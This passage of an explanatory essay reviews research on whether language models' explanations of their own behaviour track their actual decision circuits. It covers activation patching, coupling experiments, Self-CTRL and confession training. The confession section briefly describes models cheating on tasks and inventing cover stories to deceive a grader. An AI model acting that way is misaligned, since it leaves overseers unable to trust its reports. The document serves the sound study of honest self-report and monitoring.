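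The loss may explain the reversal. A model that describes its current behaviour matches the label whenever it still behaves like the original model. With the penalty it usually does, so it can easily reach a low loss by using the answering circuit to write the explanation. Without the penalty, that method often gives the wrong label, and predicting the original model's behaviour separately works better. The colour-naming networks likewise separated their tasks mainly when crosstalk caused errors.

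### New behaviour with no explanation labels

In the main experiment, explanation training itself causes the drift, so the training might shape the explanations first and pull the answers towards them, rather than the explanations following the answers. This would also involve shared circuits, but it would be much less useful to anyone monitoring the model.

A further experiment shows that, for at least one kind of change, training a model's behaviour also changes its explanations. Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense questions in the same format as the real ones, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen" under the "Lomar schema". They trained the model to give a fixed answer to each, while training it to explain itself only on the real questions. The model then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model that had the same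 explanation training but was not trained on the nonsense questions could predict those explanations only at chance.

The model also explained its choices correctly on 79.8% of new nonsense questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations. It nearly always followed the hint on these, so the hard part was naming the letter it would have chosen without the hint. General knowledge would not have helped, because the questions have no right answers and the model's choices were spread almost evenly over the four letters. The explanations almost certainly drew on whatever machinery picks the letter.

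The researchers also mixed in more ordinary training data. For the hint task, they added real conversations with users and warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to make models more flattering. For the refusal task, they added web text and blunt refusals. All four datasets changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. They also fitted the new behaviour better than explanations from a model trained without the extra data.

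This result is encouraging for the bank's loan model. If later training made its decisions depend on postcodes, the bank might find out by asking the model, without preparing new explanation labels. But Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single type of explanation and asked it about a cue they had already picked out. The bank would likewise have to think of asking about postcodes.

### Patching the answer and the explanation together

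Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model. They paired questions that had the same hint but different explanations. Removing the hint would change the answer to one question in each pair but not the other. The request for an explanation contains the original question, so they could patch the same place in both prompts. They copied the activity at one layer and one token from one question into the other, then measured the effects on the answer and the explanation separately.

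They expressed each effect as a normalised difference in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

$$\text{NLD}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Patching copies activity from one question, the source, into another, the target. If the score is 4 in the source and 1 in the target, and patching raises the target's score to 2.2, the effect is 0.4, the share of the gap that patching closed. The largest effects on the answer were about 0.4.

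Across combinations of layer and token, effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the penalised model, 0.53 in the unpenalised one, and 0.20 in the original. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation uses the same activity as the answer.

Some correlation would appear even with two separate circuits, because both have to read the same question. The unpenalised model gives a better measure of this effect than the original model's 0.20, because the original model can barely do the explanation task. The unpenalised model reads the same prompts and can explain the original model's behaviour reasonably well, but its correlation is much lower, so reading the same question is probably not enough to explain the 0.89. Still, the unpenalised model's explanations describe different behaviour from the behaviour its answers show, so the same information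 about a question could push the two in different directions. That would lower the correlation without changing how much the two circuits share.

Patching also replaces all the activity at a given place. The answer might depend on one direction in that activity and the explanation on another, as in the tanh networks whose tasks separated only after a rotation, and patching would change both directions at once. The test suggested for the loan model would be more precise. Here it would mean changing only how strongly the hint affects the answer, then checking whether the role attributed to the hint in the explanation changes.

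### Simulating the answer without the hint

Even if the circuit is shared, the model may just be simulating its answer without the hint, rather than examining why it gave its answer. Binder and colleagues suggested that self-prediction may work this way. A simulation would reuse the answering circuit, so its output would change whenever that circuit changed. This would explain the coupling and the success on nonsense questions, and would fit the weaker result on refusals.

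*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this kind of simulation can give a model privileged access to its behaviour without any second-order computation, meaning a representation *about* another of the model's internal states. The paper likens a model that simulates its answer to an ordinary program, which computes with stored values but has no description of them. Some programs are reflective, meaning that they can also look up what they are storing and use what they find.

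Simulating the decision is enough for a counterfactual explanation. If the loan model simulates an application without the postcode and finds that it would approve it, the applicant learns something true and useful, and the report is based on the process that makes the decisions. But the simulation does not show how the postcode affected the decision, for instance whether the model treated it as a sign of low income. Haiku's account of its addition was wrong about how it reached the answer, and simulating the sum again would not have corrected that.

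The one result from Guo and colleagues that bears on simulation is mixed. They repeated the patching test with the answer the model gives when there is no hint. If the explanation came from simulating that answer, the same patches should affect both. They did when the researchers patched activity from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer would not. The researchers found no such link in the other direction and can't explain the asymmetry. This version of the test is also noisier, because the prompts with and without the hint don't have the patched tokens in common, and the effects were about half as large.

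### When coupling appears

The researchers varied several parts of the training on the hint task:

| What they varied | Coupling | No coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty, $\lambda$ | About 0.005 and above | Below that |
| Labels that fit current behaviour | 70% and above | 60% and below |
| Rank of the adapter | 96 to 256 | 32 to 80 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and above | 0.000005 |

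Their main hypothesis is that coupling needs labels that mostly agree with what the model does at that point in training. To test this directly (second row), the researchers made new labels at every training step. A chosen share described the model's current behaviour, and the rest were wrong at random. Whatever the share, behaviour matched the original model's on only about half of the questions throughout. Agreement between the labels and the model's current behaviour therefore seems to matter more than staying close to the original model.

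The 70% threshold probably does not hold in general. At 60%, the correct explanation is still by far the most common label, so a model that always described its current behaviour would do best. The collapse must therefore come from how training proceeds. The researchers also had to use five times their usual learning rate in this experiment, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate.

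Their experiment with another model's labels fits the threshold poorly. They replaced some or all of Qwen's explanation labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour near its original. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of the questions, so if agreement below 60% always prevented coupling, training on Llama's labels alone should have prevented it. Although the accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69% in that case, they still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's. The lower learning rate may explain why, or Llama's labels may do less harm than random ones because their errors are more systematic.

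Guo and colleagues count the learning-rate results against their own hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from the behaviour its labels described, which should have weakened coupling, but the gap between the two scores grew. They suggest that large steps may make the explanation rely on the existing answering circuit, but they did not test this.

Part of the growth may be arithmetic. The gap equals $d(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})$, so it widens as the models disagree on more questions, even if the explanations are no more likely to fit current behaviour on each one. With $p_{\text{new}}=0.79$ and $p_{\text{old}}=0.21$, raising $d$ from 5% to 30% raises the gap from 3 points to 17. A model that has hardly drifted can't show a large gap, however closely its explanations follow its behaviour. The share of disagreements on which the explanation fits current behaviour would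 be a better measure for comparing learning rates. But this can't explain why there was any coupling after so much drift, when the unpenalised model had also drifted a long way and showed the reverse.

The adapter results are a second problem for the hypothesis. The main experiments changed all the weights, but the researchers also tried low-rank adapters like those in the studies of risk-seeking models, where a rank-1 adapter was enough to make a model take risks and describe itself as a risk-taker. Here, behaviour drifted at every rank, but coupling appeared only from rank 96 upwards. The results may differ because a single added direction can feed into both behaviour and self-description, whereas connecting an explanation to the answering circuit for thousands of different questions may take a larger change.

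This might help explain a negative result. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty when they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. The penalty limited the change in the model's ordinary behaviour to about what storing its weights at a quarter of the usual precision would cause, but the model's predictions did not improve. Karvonen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since their models had shown no privileged access. However, they used adapters of rank 64, in the range where Guo and colleagues saw no coupling. They also scored predictions against the original model's behaviour, so a model that described its own drift would have lost points. The two studies differ in other ways, including the scaling of the adapters and the range of behaviours, so rank is only one possible explanation.

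### Grading explanations against current behaviour

Instead of using fixed labels, researchers can score each explanation against what the model does now. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model writes an explanation $e$ and produces a behaviour $y$ in separate conversations, so it can't copy one from the other. A function $\phi(e,y)$ scores how well the explanation predicts the behaviour. The loss is

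$$L=-\mathbb E\Big[\phi(e,y)\big(\mu\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\mu)\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\big)\Big],$$

where the score itself counts as a fixed reward. With $\mu=0$, training changes the explanations to fit the behaviour. With $\mu=1$, it changes the behaviour to fit the explanations.

In one experiment, a model learned to produce sequences of flips for 100 imaginary coins with different biases, and to state the biases of half of them. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that predicted its own flips for 40 of the others. For example, if it produces 7 heads in 10 flips, stating a bias of 0.7 gives a log-likelihood of −6.1, while stating 0.5 gives −6.9. On the last ten coins, where it had never received feedback on its stated biases, the match between stated and actual bias rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model that had learned the true biases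 of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are a small test, but the result suggests that the reward taught the model to use what it had learned from producing flips rather than give stock answers.

In the other experiment, the model wrote rules about which requests it would refuse. A separate model used these rules to predict the refusals, and explanation training raised its accuracy from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training reduced the first model's failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, without making it refuse many more harmless ones. The score could not be computed exactly in this experiment, so the first model itself judged whether a response followed a rule.

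In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then, when asked, confess whether it had followed its instructions and policies. A grader checks the confession against the answer just given and rewards it only for honesty. This reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. The method relies on the assumption that admitting misconduct is easier than inventing a cover story that deceives the grader.

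Unlike Guo and colleagues' labels, confession labels can't go out of date, because the grader looks at each new answer. But confessions are weaker evidence of a shared circuit, because the model writes its confession with the answer in front of it and could often find the fault by reading the text, as another model could. Separate rewards for the answer and the confession don't imply separate circuits either, since both rewards change the same weights. The test suggested for Haiku, which alters the activity behind an answer but keeps its text fixed, could show whether confessions depend on more than the text.

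### Li's case for consistency in both directions

Belinda Li, who worked on *Introspective Coupling* and *Self-CTRL*, proposes a wider programme in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Li wants models to explain themselves in ordinary conversation, so that a user given a diagnosis of acid reflux, for example, could ask the model how it reached that diagnosis. Specialised tools for examining a model's internals are hard to scale and inaccessible to most users, and the reasoning that models write out may not reflect how they reached an answer.

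Li argues that explanations and behaviour should each constrain the other. Training explanations to fit behaviour makes them accurate. If the model's diagnoses lean towards whatever the user suggests, it should say so, and if later training removes this habit, its account should change. Training behaviour to fit explanations acts as regularisation, because it favours behaviour that can be described briefly and is consistent across contexts. It would also give users more control. If a user asked the model to ignore a patient's gender and the model said it was doing so, it would be more likely to actually ignore it.

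A model that refuses every request and says so is perfectly consistent but useless, so *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes optimising consistency together with an ordinary training objective, which would penalise such a model. Consistency also does not guarantee that behaviour and explanation share a circuit, since two separate circuits that always agree would earn the same loss as a shared one. Training behaviour to fit explanations might even hide separate circuits, by removing the disagreements that would reveal them.

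Li lists several unsolved problems. Labels go out of date as the model changes, though Guo and colleagues' results make this less pressing, at least for simple cues. Many training examples are also too easy. Anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn to explain such cases without using information about its own processing. Li also asks which kinds of introspection ordinary training already produces, whether a model trained on one type of explanation can give another, and whether an inexpensive general objective could teach introspection as predicting text teaches language. A further question is what level of detail would help people, since few users would benefit from hearing which neuron was active.

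Learning to explain might also make a model worse at other things. Guo and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks. A model trained on hints and user conversations lost at most about two points. One trained on refusals and web text lost about five points on school mathematics and nearly seven on a test of truthfulness. Both models had extra training data, so the losses may not come from learning to explain. Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding explanation training last, with a penalty for changing ordinary behaviour. This would protect the finished model, but researchers couldn't see whether explanations follow changes made during the rest of training.

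The last problem on Li's list is what happens inside a model when it introspects. It might have a single representation of itself that shapes both its behaviour and its explanations, or it might have general ways of translating its internal activity into words. Guo and colleagues' patching results are compatible with either, and with simulation. Li's definition of introspection is meant to exclude simulation by requiring a model to explain itself better than an outsider with equal resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs. On the hint task, such an outsider could delete the hint, run the model again and read the new answer.
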